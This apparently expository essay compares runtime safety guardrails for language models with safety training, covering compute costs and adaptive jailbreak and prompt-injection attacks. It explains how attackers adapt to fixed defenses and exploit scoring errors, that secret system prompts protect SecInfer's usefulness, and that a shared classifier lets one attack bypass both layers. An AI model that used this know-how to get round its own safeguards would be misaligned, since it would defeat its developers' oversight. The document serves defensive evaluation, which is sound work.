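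Larger searches take much more computing time. Ji and colleagues measured these times with Alpaca-7B on V100s, which are older GPUs. "Safe" means within the safety budget. Best-of-500 and InferenceGuard used that budget to choose answers, while ARGS and RE-Control optimized only for reward.

| Method | Time per answer (s) | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 1.1 | 29.5% |
| RE-Control | 1.7 | 29.5% |
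| InferenceGuard with critic | 71 | 91.0% |
| ARGS | 82 | 28.2% |
| Best-of-500 | 145 | 65.7% |

InferenceGuard is safer than best-of-500 and takes half the time, so dropping bad branches early helps. But its 71 seconds is still far too long for a chatbot. On Beaver-7B, InferenceGuard took 39 seconds and all its answers were safe, while best-of-100 took 40 seconds and 97.2% of its answers were safe.

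ARGS is slow because it scores 20 candidate tokens separately at every position. Qiu and colleagues measured how much computation such scoring takes in a beam search guarded by Llama Guard, which had about an eighth as many weights as the model it guarded. Exploring four candidates per branch instead of two raised the computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations and lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks from 78% to 56%. Best-of-N lowered the success rate to about 50% with roughly 90 trillion operations.

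The proposed remedy is to use the reward model that SEAT adopted, which would score all 20 candidates in one call. Branches that begin with the same words also share the stored computation for those words.

### Replacing the search with one pass

Training can also move the search out of run time altogether. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, train a small network to produce a correction directly. Their method, DDPO, works like this:

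1. Before training, the developer finds the layer where activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ most. In the five models tested, it lay between 62% and 81% of the way through.
2. When a query arrives, the model processes it up to that layer, with an empty placeholder added to the prompt.
3. The small network reads the activation at the prompt's last token and outputs one vector.
4. That vector replaces the placeholder, and the remaining layers use it while the model writes the whole answer.

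Training adjusts only the small network, to make the model refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones. In the cost formula, p is zero and only c remains. Obidov and colleagues call the overhead minimal but report no timings. Their claim is very plausible, because on Llama-3-8B a two-layer network of the size they used has about 4 million weights, equal to 0.05% of the model's, and runs once per answer.

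DDPO also cut the average success rate of nine kinds of static attack from 6.8% to 0.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 71.2% to 1.0% on OpenChat, a model with weak safety training. OpenChat still answered 95.6% of harmless prompts that look harmful, down from 96.5%. When the researchers trained one fixed vector on the same data and used it for every prompt, attacks on OpenChat succeeded 79.3% of the time, so the defense depends on fitting the vector to each prompt.

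DDPO saves computation but never scores the answer, so it can't detect when its correction has failed or use more computation on a difficult prompt. Its network also takes only the prompt as input, so it can't respond if the answer turns harmful halfway through. A developer could use DDPO on every query and keep a slower search for answers that a classifier still rates as harmful.

### Larger models, shared servers and agents

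All these timings come from models with at most 20 billion weights, and BarrierSteer's come from one with 1.5 billion. TSA's extra answers need more compute as the model grows. The compute for BarrierSteer's networks depends on the length of the activation vector, which grows much more slowly than the number of weights, so its relative overhead may well shrink in larger models. Tran and colleagues leave tests on frontier models to future work.

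These guardrails are harder to run efficiently on busy servers. Generating several answers in parallel adds little delay on a GPU with spare capacity, but on a full one the extra answers displace other users' answers. Servers also usually generate the next token for many users in the same step, so one slow correction can delay all of them. If 32 users share a step and each has a one-in-ten chance of triggering a correction, 97% of steps include at least one, so a trigger that skips 90% of the corrections for each user saves almost no time. With a one-in-a-thousand chance, only 3% of steps would slow down.

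AI agents may call a model hundreds of times in one task, and each step usually has to wait for the one before. The ten moderation calls in a typical TSA search on Llama take 1.7 seconds, or about 0.17 seconds each if TSA makes them in sequence. At that rate, checking every step of a 200-step task would add 34 seconds. If two steps triggered searches, those would add another 24 seconds, bringing the total delay to about a minute, which is tolerable in a task that takes an hour.

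TSA could require far more computation on long prompts. The jailbreak prompts in its tests averaged 142 tokens, while an agent's prompt can include whole files and a record of everything it has done. Best-of-N can process such a prompt once and reuse the stored result for every answer. TSA changes the embedding of every token, so the model must reprocess the prompt for each of the eight noisy copies and once more after the step. For a 100,000-token prompt, one round of TSA processes 900,000 tokens before the agent can continue.

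## Attackers who adapt to the defense

One argument for accepting these drawbacks is that a guardrail that optimizes each response runs after the attacker has chosen a prompt, and can fit its correction to that prompt. Safety training sets a model's behavior before any attack, so attackers can study the model for as long as they like before choosing a prompt.

Suppose a guardrail has two settings. Setting A stops jailbreaks that use role-play but misses those disguised as code, and setting B does the opposite. A developer who must pick one in advance loses to any attacker who knows which it is, while a guardrail that picks after the prompt arrives can stop both kinds. In symbols, with H for the actual harm of a response,

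max_x min_z H(f(x, z)) ≤ min_z max_x H(f(x, z))

On the left, the attacker picks the prompt x and the guardrail then picks the best z for it. On the right, the developer fixes one z for every prompt and the attacker then picks x. The left side is never larger, so the guardrail does at least as well by choosing last, provided it picks the best z.

The reply is that the guardrail doesn't choose freely. It follows a rule g, written in advance, that turns each prompt x into a setting g(x). The model and the optimizer together form one fixed procedure, and an attacker can study that procedure just as well as a model alone. The worst case is then

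max_x H(f(x, g(x)))

The attacker still moves last, because they pick x after the developer has settled on g. A bad rule can even do worse than a single well-chosen setting, which is the right side of the inequality. Randomness in the optimizer doesn't change this much, because attackers can try again. If a jailbreak gets past a randomized guardrail 2% of the time, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 87%.

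Moving last is therefore enough only under three conditions:

- For every prompt, some setting within the guardrail's reach gives a safe response.
- The optimizer finds such a setting before it stops.
- The safety score is low only when the response really is harmless.

An attacker needs a prompt that breaks just one of these conditions. A guardrail that can always fall back on a refusal easily meets the first, but TSA and plain best-of-N return only what the model writes, so they may not meet it. TSA's failures on Gemma 3-1B show that one of the first two conditions can fail in practice. An attacker can also deliberately look for the scoring errors that a search runs into by accident.

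This also explains how a guardrail can have no failures on a benchmark and still be easy to break. Suppose it fails on one in 10,000 phrasings of harmful requests. A benchmark of 2,000 random phrasings has an 82% chance of finding no failures, but an attacker who tries 50,000 has a 99% chance of finding at least one. Real attackers should need fewer tries, since they can learn from each failed attempt.

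### Nine defenses for image classifiers

Researchers had this argument some years earlier about input purification and related defenses for image classifiers. Attackers make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it in ways too small for most people to notice. In 2022, Croce and colleagues re-tested nine of the defenses against attackers who knew everything about each defense except its random numbers.

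The table shows accuracy under attack, the share of altered images that the classifier still labels correctly. The images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the attacker could change each color value by about 3% of its range.

| What the defense optimizes | Claimed (%) | Re-measured (%) | Same model, no defense (%) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, to pass an attack detector (1 step) | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
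| Image, so that varied copies get similar outputs | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Image, to remove noise with a generative model | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
| Hidden activations, to undo corruption | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Image, to raise the classifier's confidence | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Image, to pass an attack detector (10 steps) | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Features, to reach a stable state | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
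| Image, to restore natural structure | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Image, to undermine a wrong label | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |

Every defense was less accurate than claimed, and four lost more than half of their claimed accuracy. Five of the nine used a classifier already trained to resist attack. None of those five improved the classifier, and four made it worse. Three of the four losses were only one or two points, which could be chance because most tests used 1,000 images, so it is safer to conclude that those three defenses gave no benefit than that they did harm. The ten-step detector defense appears to have done real harm, since it lost 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on a similar dataset with 100 classes.

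Optimization helped some classifiers that had no resistance of their own. The denoising defense raised accuracy from zero to 33.7%, but it took 176 times as long, and several other classifiers in the table are much more accurate without any optimization.

The defense that edits hidden activations is the most similar to SaP and BarrierSteer. It uses gradient descent to add a correction at each layer. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack, with the limit on changes set to a quarter of the usual size, and argued that adaptive attacks on it were infeasible. When Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defense and repeated the original kind of test, they measured 34.5%, the figure in the table. An attack that took the defense into account reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger version reduced it to 5.6%.

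### Why the original tests were too easy

Most of the original tests used static attacks, which are images altered to fool the classifier without its defense. These tests measure whether the defense can repair alterations made without taking it into account.

Some of these tests contained fewer attacks than their designers thought. A popular attack program returned the original photograph whenever it failed to fool the undefended classifier. For a resistant classifier, that happened with more than half of the photographs, so the defense's measured accuracy included correct labels on unaltered pictures. Under this default, the stable-state defense seemed to raise accuracy from 53.9% to 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues used the failed attempts instead, accuracy with the defense was 52.2%.

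The confidence-raising defense was misleading in a different way. It made the classifier report high confidence almost everywhere, which removed the signal that many attack programs follow, but it didn't move the boundaries between labels. An attack that used only the final label got the same result, 66.6%, with and without the defense. Other tests didn't properly account for the defense's randomness or stopped too early.

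In one paper, a crude one-step attack often beat a more thorough one, and in two others, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. Results like these usually mean that the stronger attack wasn't working properly, because an attacker who knows more can always fall back on the simpler method.

Croce and colleagues recommend checking several things:

- Reuse attacks from the undefended model, including failed ones, since an attempt that failed there may work on the combination.
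- Use attacks that need only the system's outputs to check that the defense beats the undefended model.
- Attack the complete procedure with full knowledge of its parts, allowing for any randomness.
- Build attacks for the particular defense, and expect them to be stronger than generic ones.

They also ask for gains to be weighed against the computing required. They suggest that a search could still be worthwhile if it forced attackers to use more computing than the defender.

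### What carries over to language models

The main argument applies unchanged to a language model with an optimizer attached, because that is also a fixed procedure. The numbers don't transfer, because some differences between the two settings favor the attacker and others favor the defender.

Someone attacking an image classifier has to keep changes to the image within a small, exact limit, while someone writing a jailbreak can send any text. But pixel values vary almost smoothly, so attack programs can improve an image in tiny steps. Text changes one token at a time, which makes automated attacks less reliable. This helps defenders somewhat, but it also makes a good test result harder to interpret, because the attacks may have failed due to a strong defense or their own weakness.

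The biggest difference from image classifiers is probably that a language model can refuse. An image classifier must output a label, and an optimizer that cleans the image can't check whether that label is right. A text guardrail can score the finished answer and return a refusal if the score is bad. This makes it much easier to guarantee that a safe response exists, but the guardrail then depends almost entirely on its score.

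Experience with language models has so far been similar to that with images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke 12 recent defenses, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally been reported to have rates near zero. Adapting a model during use may also create new risks, as *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) argues about methods that continue to train the model.

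### Adaptive attacks on BarrierSteer and SaP

BarrierSteer has the most informative published test among the guardrails that edit activations. Tran and colleagues ran one adaptive attack, which searched for working prompts while the steering was active, and excluded it from the barriers' training data. The table compares its success rates, in percent, with those of the nine static attacks. The ± figures are standard deviations over repeated training runs.

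| Model | Static, no defense | Static, BarrierSteer | Adaptive, no defense | Adaptive, SaP | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50 | 0.00 | 70 | 67 | 53 ± 23 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19 | 0.83 | 74 | 70 | 19.6 ± 2.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.06 | 1.28 | 72 | 76 | 1.6 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89 | 0.66 | 62 | 63 | 24.8 ± 1.8 |

A defense's results against static attacks barely predict its results against adaptive ones. BarrierSteer had its best static result on Gemma, where it stopped every attack, but Gemma was also where it did worst against adaptive attacks, more than half of which succeeded. Against SaP, which moves activations into a region with flat sides, adaptive attacks succeeded between 63% and 76% of the time. The average was 69%, the same as with no defense.

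Chen and colleagues, who designed SaP, reported an average attack success rate of 0.26% on Llama2 across nine attacks. One of the nine was adaptive, so it can't have succeeded more than about 2.3% of the time. Tran and colleagues measured 76% for their adaptive attack on the same model. The stricter data split and different settings may contribute, but a gap this large suggests that the two groups' adaptive attacks differed greatly in strength. A claim that a defense survived "an adaptive attack" is therefore hard to evaluate without knowing how hard the attacker tried.

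BarrierSteer's results also depend on its strength α, which sets how firmly it pushes activations toward the safe region. These are its adaptive attack success rates at four strengths:

| Model | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 64.0 | 67.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 61.3 | 19.6 | 11.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 18.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 24.8 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

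The average adaptive rate would be 44% instead of 25% if α were 0.01 on all four models, rather than 0.1 on all but Qwen2.

On Gemma, the 53% is the lowest result across the seven strengths that Tran and colleagues tried. The other six gave between 64% and 73%, and the 53% result varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points. BarrierSteer probably offers Gemma little protection against this attack. Increasing the strength doesn't help, which suggests that the barriers often rate the activations as safe and so don't trigger a correction. In that case, a better optimizer wouldn't help, because the problem is in the score.

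On Ministral and Qwen2, by contrast, the success rate of adaptive attacks falls as α rises, so the barriers evidently detect many of these attacks, and the default correction is too weak. On Qwen2, raising α from 0.01 to 0.2 cuts that rate from 24.8% to 4.7%, but it also raises refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 29% to 67%. Some of the apparent robustness at high α therefore comes from the model answering very little.

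BarrierSteer's clearest success is on Llama2, where it cut the attack success rate to 1.6% with almost no extra refusals. But this attack seems easy to disrupt on Llama2. Self-Reminder, which only adds a few sentences about responsible behavior to the prompt, cut the rate from 72% to 2%. BarrierSteer is still clearly the better defense there, because the model refused 43% of safe prompts with it, compared with 68% with Self-Reminder.

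Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a static rate near zero doesn't mean the defense is absolutely robust, and they call for attacks that optimize jointly over the prompt and the steering response. Even so, reducing the rate from 74% to 20% on Ministral with few extra refusals is a substantial gain that would slow down many attackers, though probably not the most persistent ones.

### Running TSA's optimizer in reverse

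Saglam and Kalogerias tested TSA only on fixed sets of prompts, so its results of zero, like BarrierSteer's static results, don't measure how well it resists attackers who adapt. They also discuss an experiment that sounds adversarial, in which they reversed TSA's search to raise the harm score and see whether it could produce jailbreaks. The reversed search did not produce meaningfully harmful answers.

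They attribute the failure to safety training. A chat model's ordinary answers already score near zero, so small random changes to the embeddings produce score differences that are mostly noise and can't guide the optimizer. Training also makes the model keep refusing across a broad region around each prompt. They conclude that attackers with small budgets have difficulty moving the model away from safe behavior.

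The explanation is plausible, and it fits the earlier observation that Llama's harmful answers are close to a boundary while its refusals seem more stable. But the experiment replaces the guardrail's search with one in the opposite direction, so it tests whether the model can withstand this optimizer. It isn't an adaptive attack on the guardrail and doesn't show whether TSA would withstand one.

The reversed search is also a weak test of the model. Its optimizer takes a few short steps based on a handful of noisy measurements, so a better optimizer might succeed where it fails. Ordinary text is more effective, since some WildJailbreak prompts drew flagged answers from Llama before TSA intervened. Saglam and Kalogerias ran the reversed search in earlier experiments but give no success rates for it.

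The attacker in this experiment isn't very realistic either. Someone who can edit the embeddings controls the computer that runs the model and could switch TSA off. The attackers who matter to a company running TSA can only type prompts. A proper test would let them search for prompts while TSA is running and have an independent judge grade the final answers. Until someone runs such a test, the TSA paper's claim that the method is "agnostic to the attack mechanism" is only a hypothesis.

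### SecInfer: testing each component

*SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more thorough example. It describes a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page. The defense resembles best-of-N. The model answers five times under different system prompts with instructions to reason in different ways, and SecInfer returns the answer that best fits the user's task. For multiple-choice questions this is the most common valid answer, and for open-ended ones a second model chooses.

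Liu and colleagues designed six adaptive attacks, each aimed at a specific part of the defense: the reasoning, the repeated sampling or the final selection. Some of their attackers had full access to both models, one also knew the secret system prompts, and one could replace the whole document. Targeting the parts separately is useful because a successful attack shows which one to repair.

No attack made the system carry out the injected task more than 6% of the time, averaged over the eight injected tasks. Without a defense, the same attacks reached 82%. But the attacks also often stopped the system from doing the user's task, so they mostly succeed if the attacker only wants to stop an assistant from working. On news classification, the system's accuracy was 86% with no attack, 52% when the attacker had to guess the system prompts, and 3% when the attacker knew them. The system's usefulness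 under attack therefore depends heavily on keeping those prompts secret.

SecInfer offers little protection when the injected task is the same kind of task as the user's. If the user asks whether a review is positive and the attacker wants the wrong verdict, that verdict still looks like a proper answer. In such a case, SecInfer reduced the attack success rate only from 90% to 79%. Drawing more samples wouldn't solve this, because the selection step checks whether an answer fits the task, not whether it is correct.

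The designers of the defense also designed these six attacks, none of which combines knowledge of the system prompts with an attack on the judge. An outside group free to choose its own methods might find stronger attacks.

### Standards for a convincing test

An average over attacks can hide the success rate of the strongest one. SaP's original average on Qwen2 was only about 12%, although the adaptive attack must have succeeded nearly every time. An attacker will use whichever method works best, so a paper should report the highest rate as well as the average. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports the maximum over four families of adaptive attack for a defense against injected instructions. The defense stopped 94% of static attacks and 87% of those built to break it. A modest drop like this is more reassuring than a perfect score against static attacks with no adaptive test.

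Researchers should also report how many attempts the attacker had and whether more would have helped. *AttriGuard* (2026), which protects AI agents from injected instructions, allowed 200 queries per case in its adaptive test. Attacks succeeded in about 7% of cases with a Gemini model and 10% with a Llama model, while several rival defenses that had done well against static attacks did much worse. The researchers repeated the Gemini test with 500 queries to check that the query limit didn't explain the low rate. The test had only 61 cases, so these rates represent four and six successes and are rough estimates.

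An attack on a guardrail that optimizes each response has to run against the whole system, with the trigger, search and stopping rule all active. The undefended model should face an equally strong attack, or the guardrail may look effective only because the attack on it was weaker. A judge that the guardrail never queries should grade the answers. Harmless requests should also go through the system at the same settings, because a model can easily become robust by refusing, as Qwen2 did at high strength.

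Developers should also measure how long an attack takes. If each attempt against TSA takes 12 seconds instead of two, an attacker who needs 10,000 attempts in sequence waits 33 hours instead of six. That delay gives a company more time to notice and suspend the account, but it does little against someone who can run an open copy of the same model and guardrail on many machines at once.

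## Comparison with making the model safer in training

Someone who runs their own copy of an open model can leave the guardrail out. Safety training is harder to remove because it changes the model's weights. It also adds no computation to a query, so a guardrail that searches for each answer has to offer a benefit that training doesn't to justify the extra computation.

### Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and Circuit Breakers

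In ordinary RLHF, people pick the better of two responses, judging helpfulness and harmlessness together. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected the two judgments separately. Their example is a question about how to become a serial killer, for which a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. People also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and these labels set the zero point of the cost scale, with harmful responses above it and harmless ones below.

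Training then alternates between two updates. One changes the language model's weights to increase the average reward minus λ times the average cost. The other raises λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowers it when the average is under. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds on Alpaca-7B, and from the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find new training prompts. They limited the average cost because keeping every response under the limit, though ideal, is hard to achieve with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that even the average stays under the limit.

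SafeDPO, which Geon-Hyeong Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no reinforcement learning. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred response, a rejected response and a safety label for each response (*Suan*, 2026). Like DPO, SafeDPO changes the model's weights to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. But if people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, SafeDPO first swaps the two, so that training treats the safe response as the preferred one. It also adds a margin to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, which makes training push their likelihoods further apart. *BSO* (2026) notes that this margin is a heuristic and doesn't follow from the objective.

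Circuit Breakers changes the model's hidden activations. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained LoRA adapters, which are small matrices that add to the model's existing weights. The training has two losses:

- On harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the new model's activation and the original model's, with negative values counted as zero. It reaches zero when the two are perpendicular, so the later layers no longer receive the activation that led to the harmful answer.
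- On harmless text, the loss is the distance between the two activations, which keeps ordinary behavior as it was.

Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both. The aim is similar to BarrierSteer's, but the finished model needs no checks or corrections while it writes. The average success rate over nine attacks and a test with no attack fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. Scores on MT-Bench barely changed. Schwinn (2024) re-tested the method in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* and concluded that its original robustness claims may be too optimistic.

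### One objective, two places to pursue it

LARA's derivation starts from the same constrained problem that Safe RLHF tries to solve. The ideal probability π*(y) of a response y is proportional to π0(y) exp((r − λc)/β), where π0(y) is its probability under the original model. If the original model gives the three responses in LARA's example equally often, their ideal probabilities with λ = 0.6 and β = 1 are 32%, 48% and 20%.

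There are two ways to get answers in these proportions. A developer can train the model until it produces them by itself, or leave the model as it is, sample many answers and select among them. SafeDPO builds on DPO, which uses the same kind of formula in reverse. Solving it for the score gives

r − λc = β·log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out when training compares two answers, which is why DPO needs no separate reward model.

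In theory both methods give the same result, but they fall short of it in different ways. Best-of-20 can make an answer at most 20 times as likely, so an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts will appear at most once in 500. Training has no such limit. However, a trained model has to generalize from its training prompts to new ones, and nothing scores its answer before the user sees it. Best-of-20 scores the candidates for each query, so it can catch a failure that the training didn't cover.

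### Best-of-20 against Safe RLHF and SafeDPO

Chittepu and colleagues came closest to a like-for-like test. For each base model, every method started from the same version fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, and Safe RLHF and LARA had the same limit on average cost. The test used 1,024 BeaverTails prompts for Llama-3.2-3B but only 256 for Qwen-2.5-3B, so the Llama results deserve more weight.

On Llama, Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness according to both GPT-4o-mini and the dedicated reward and cost models. Best-of-20 with LARA's calibrated λ was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless according to the dedicated models, but the two were about equal according to GPT-4o-mini.

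The win over SafeDPO is fairly weak evidence. SafeDPO had no public code, so Chittepu and colleagues wrote their own version using the settings from its paper. The dedicated judges may also favor best-of-20, because they aren't fully independent of the models that score its candidates, whereas SafeDPO never optimizes such a score. This would explain why the advantage disappears with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

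Safe RLHF's win is more convincing because both kinds of judge agree, and it won with one answer per query instead of 20. Still, the models were small, and the test didn't include jailbreak attacks, where scoring the actual answer should matter most. It also didn't include best-of-20 on top of the Safe RLHF model, which is probably what a developer with both would use.

### BarrierSteer against Circuit Breakers

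Tran and colleagues compared BarrierSteer with a version of Circuit Breakers that they trained themselves. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

| Model | Static, no defense | Static, Circuit Breakers | Static, BarrierSteer | Adaptive, no defense | Adaptive, Circuit Breakers | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50 | 9.91 | 0.00 | 70 | 56 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19 | 30.19 | 0.83 | 74 | 66 | 19.6 |
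| Llama2-7B | 6.06 | 6.70 | 1.28 | 72 | 68 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89 | 23.88 | 0.66 | 62 | 49.3 | 24.8 |

BarrierSteer did much better everywhere except against adaptive attacks on Gemma, where its results varied too much between training runs to separate the two.

But this was probably a weak version of Circuit Breakers. It lowered the average static success rate across the four models by 30%, from 25.2% to 17.7%, whereas Zou and colleagues reported reductions of 87% and 90%. The models and attacks differ, and Zou and colleagues were testing their own method, but a gap this large suggests the training data matter.

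Zou and colleagues trained Circuit Breakers on a purpose-built set of harmful examples and a large collection of ordinary conversations. They write that the method depends heavily on how precisely the data trigger the harmful activations. For models that already refuse well, they recommend removing the harmful requests and keeping only the harmful answers, so that training doesn't interfere with refusals. Tran and colleagues instead trained every trained method on the models' own responses to attacks on 320 harmful behaviors. Llama2 rarely complied, so only 3.6% of its training tokens came from unsafe responses, compared with 15% for Qwen2, 24% for Gemma and 54% for Ministral. Circuit Breakers lowered the success rate of static attacks only on Gemma and Ministral, the two models with the largest shares of unsafe text.

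Giving both methods the same data is a fair test of which makes better use of a small set of labelled responses, and BarrierSteer clearly does. This comparison doesn't show that BarrierSteer beats the best available training. Testing that would require running it on Llama-3-8B alongside the original Circuit Breakers model, with equally strong adaptive attacks on both. The over-refusal test would also need prompts from outside XSTest, which Zou and colleagues used in training.

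### Does the guardrail need a safety-trained model?

Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that TSA amplifies a model's existing safety training but can't fully replace it. Their evidence is that the search removed every flagged answer on four models but not on Gemma 3-1B.

One failure isn't enough to establish the cause. Gemma also had the smallest embeddings of the five models, which may have left the search too little room. The explanation doesn't fit the other models neatly either. Before the search, Llama 3.1-8B had more flagged jailbreaks than any model but Gemma, but it was the easiest to fix. Calling its safety training good only because TSA worked on it would be circular.

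Other guardrails have worked on models with little or no safety training. Chittepu and colleagues used models trained only to follow instructions, and best-of-20 still roughly matched SafeDPO on Llama. InferenceGuard made most answers safe on Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training. SEAT protected Vicuna, which has little safety training, largely by stopping and refusing, which doesn't require the model to write a safe answer.

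All these results better fit a narrower claim, that safety training makes safe answers easier to find for a guardrail that returns only what the model writes. With less safety training, safe answers are rarer, so the search takes longer and fails more often. InferenceGuard took nearly twice as long per answer on Alpaca-7B as on the safety-trained Beaver-7B, and still failed more often. Running TSA on copies of one model saved at different stages of safety training would test this claim properly, because the model's size and embeddings would stay the same.

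### When training becomes cheaper

Training costs a lot once, while a guardrail costs a little on every query that needs it. If training takes T seconds of machine time, a share p of queries starts a search, and each search takes s seconds, the costs are equal after

N = T/(p·s)

queries. Tran and colleagues trained Circuit Breakers in less than an hour per model, and a TSA search on Llama took 12.2 seconds. One hour is therefore worth about 295 searches. The table also shows a much larger training effort of 1,000 hours, an invented figure for comparison.

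| Share of queries that start a search | Break-even for 1 hour of training | Break-even for 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10.9% (218 of 2,000 jailbreak prompts) | 2,700 queries | 2.7 million |
| 1% | 30,000 | 30 million |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 300 million |

At a 1% trigger rate, a service with a million queries a day would reach the first break-even point in about 43 minutes and the second in a month. These figures are rough because the training ran on two H200s and the searches on two slower workstation GPUs. If an hour on the H200s costs five times as much, every figure in the table is five times larger. The hour of training also doesn't include collecting data or testing the new model, and Safe RLHF needs people to label responses in every round.

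The formula also assumes that training eliminates all searches. If training only halves them, the savings per query are half as large and break-even takes twice as many queries. Even so, a busy service should usually train first. A guardrail makes more financial sense for a small service, or for a type of request so rare that the search hardly ever runs.

Best-of-20 matches the machine time of training after far fewer queries because it samples 20 answers to each one. If each answer takes 2 seconds of machine time, the 19 extra answers take 38 seconds, so 95 queries add about as much machine time as an hour of training. To set up LARA, developers also need a reward model and a cost model, as they do for Safe RLHF, plus 40,000 sampled answers for calibration.

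BarrierSteer doesn't save much setup time either. On Gemma-2-9B, collecting the hidden activations took 45 to 60 minutes and training the barriers took another 5 to 10, compared with less than an hour to train Circuit Breakers. The reason to choose BarrierSteer would have to be its better results or the ability to adjust it later.

### Changing the policy, refusals and access

A developer can make a guardrail stricter immediately by changing its threshold or strength, and can use different settings for a children's app and a security company. Recalculating LARA's λ for a new cost limit takes minutes if the developer has kept the sampled answers. Covering a new kind of harm takes longer, because the developer first needs a score that detects it. In BarrierSteer, this means labelling new responses and training another barrier.

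In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that training is expensive to repeat and may not keep up with new jailbreaks. Their guardrail writes a risk report on each request and adds it to the prompt. The argument is stronger for full retraining than for small adapters, which a developer can train in an hour. In both cases, the developer still has to test the changed model on harmless requests, and this may well take longer than making the change. Tran and colleagues needed one to three hours per model and method just to run MMLU and GSM8K.

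Neither approach has a clear advantage on over-refusal. In Tran and colleagues' tests, refusal rates on XSTest's safe prompts differed by less than five percentage points between Circuit Breakers and BarrierSteer on every model. Circuit Breakers refused fewer on three of the four, although it also stopped fewer attacks. On Qwen2, Circuit Breakers avoided BarrierSteer's drop in arithmetic, scoring 26.7% on GSM8K compared with 13.0%. These results don't show that a guardrail disturbs ordinary answers less than training does, although in principle it should, since it acts only on answers with bad scores while training changes the weights behind every answer.

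Access to the model often determines the choice between training and a runtime guardrail. Training requires the weights or a fine-tuning service. A company that has neither, and can only use a model through an API, usually can't use TSA or BarrierSteer either. It can still use best-of-N or revision, or screen requests as Xu and colleagues do.

If a model's weights are public, anyone can run it without the guardrail, which is separate code. An adapter shipped as a separate file is just as easy to skip, so a developer who wants Circuit Breakers to stay in place has to merge the adapter into the weights. Removing the training then takes further fine-tuning or direct edits to the weights. This is a real obstacle for casual users but perhaps a small one for anyone with a GPU, because training the adapter took less than an hour.

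### Using both, and training on the guardrail's answers

The two approaches work well together, because a safer model triggers fewer searches. GPT-OSS-20B had about a thirteenth as many flagged jailbreaks as Llama, so a guardrail that searched only after flagged answers would run about a thirteenth as often. Using both can also stop more attacks than either alone. If training stops 90% of attacks and the guardrail independently stops 90% of the rest, only 1% succeed. But if the developer uses the same classifier to label the training data and to guide the search, an attack that fools the classifier can get past both. If 5% of attacks get through this way, at least 5% succeed, however well each layer handles the others.

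A developer can also train the model on answers that the guardrail has already improved. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a suitable procedure, although its training examples come from a safer model instead of a guardrail. It adds a small trainable patch to the original model and trains it in two stages:

1. The patched model learns to reproduce the safer model's answers.
2. DPO then trains it to prefer the safer model's answer to the original model's answer for each prompt.

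The two stages together produced answers that were fluent and safe. The first stage alone kept the text fluent but made it only slightly safer, and the second alone improved safety but made the writing worse.

TSA creates the pairs for the second stage as a by-product, with the harmful draft as the rejected answer and the answer after the search as the preferred one. The Llama test on jailbreak prompts would have supplied more than 200 such pairs. After training, the model could handle those attacks without a search, and the developer could keep the guardrail for new attacks.

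Training also copies the guardrail's mistakes. If the search found a harmful answer that the moderation service rated as safe, DPO would teach the model to prefer it, and the error could spread to prompts that never triggered a search. A separate judge should therefore check the pairs before training. The training set also needs plenty of harmless prompts with their original answers, or the model may learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

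### What developers deploy

The production safeguards that developers have documented mostly combine safety training with classifiers that detect and block. Saglam and Kalogerias describe RLHF and DPO as the typical safety training for models that face users. They describe OpenAI's Moderation API as a tool for filtering outputs, blocking responses and flagging accounts. Using it to guide a search was their own idea. Anthropic's weapons filter also blocks instead of searching for a better answer. Tran and colleagues cite classifiers that read hidden activations as promising for production use, but note that these also mainly block.

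The papers on TSA, BarrierSteer and LARA report experiments on open models, not production deployments. Companies may use such methods without publishing anything about them.

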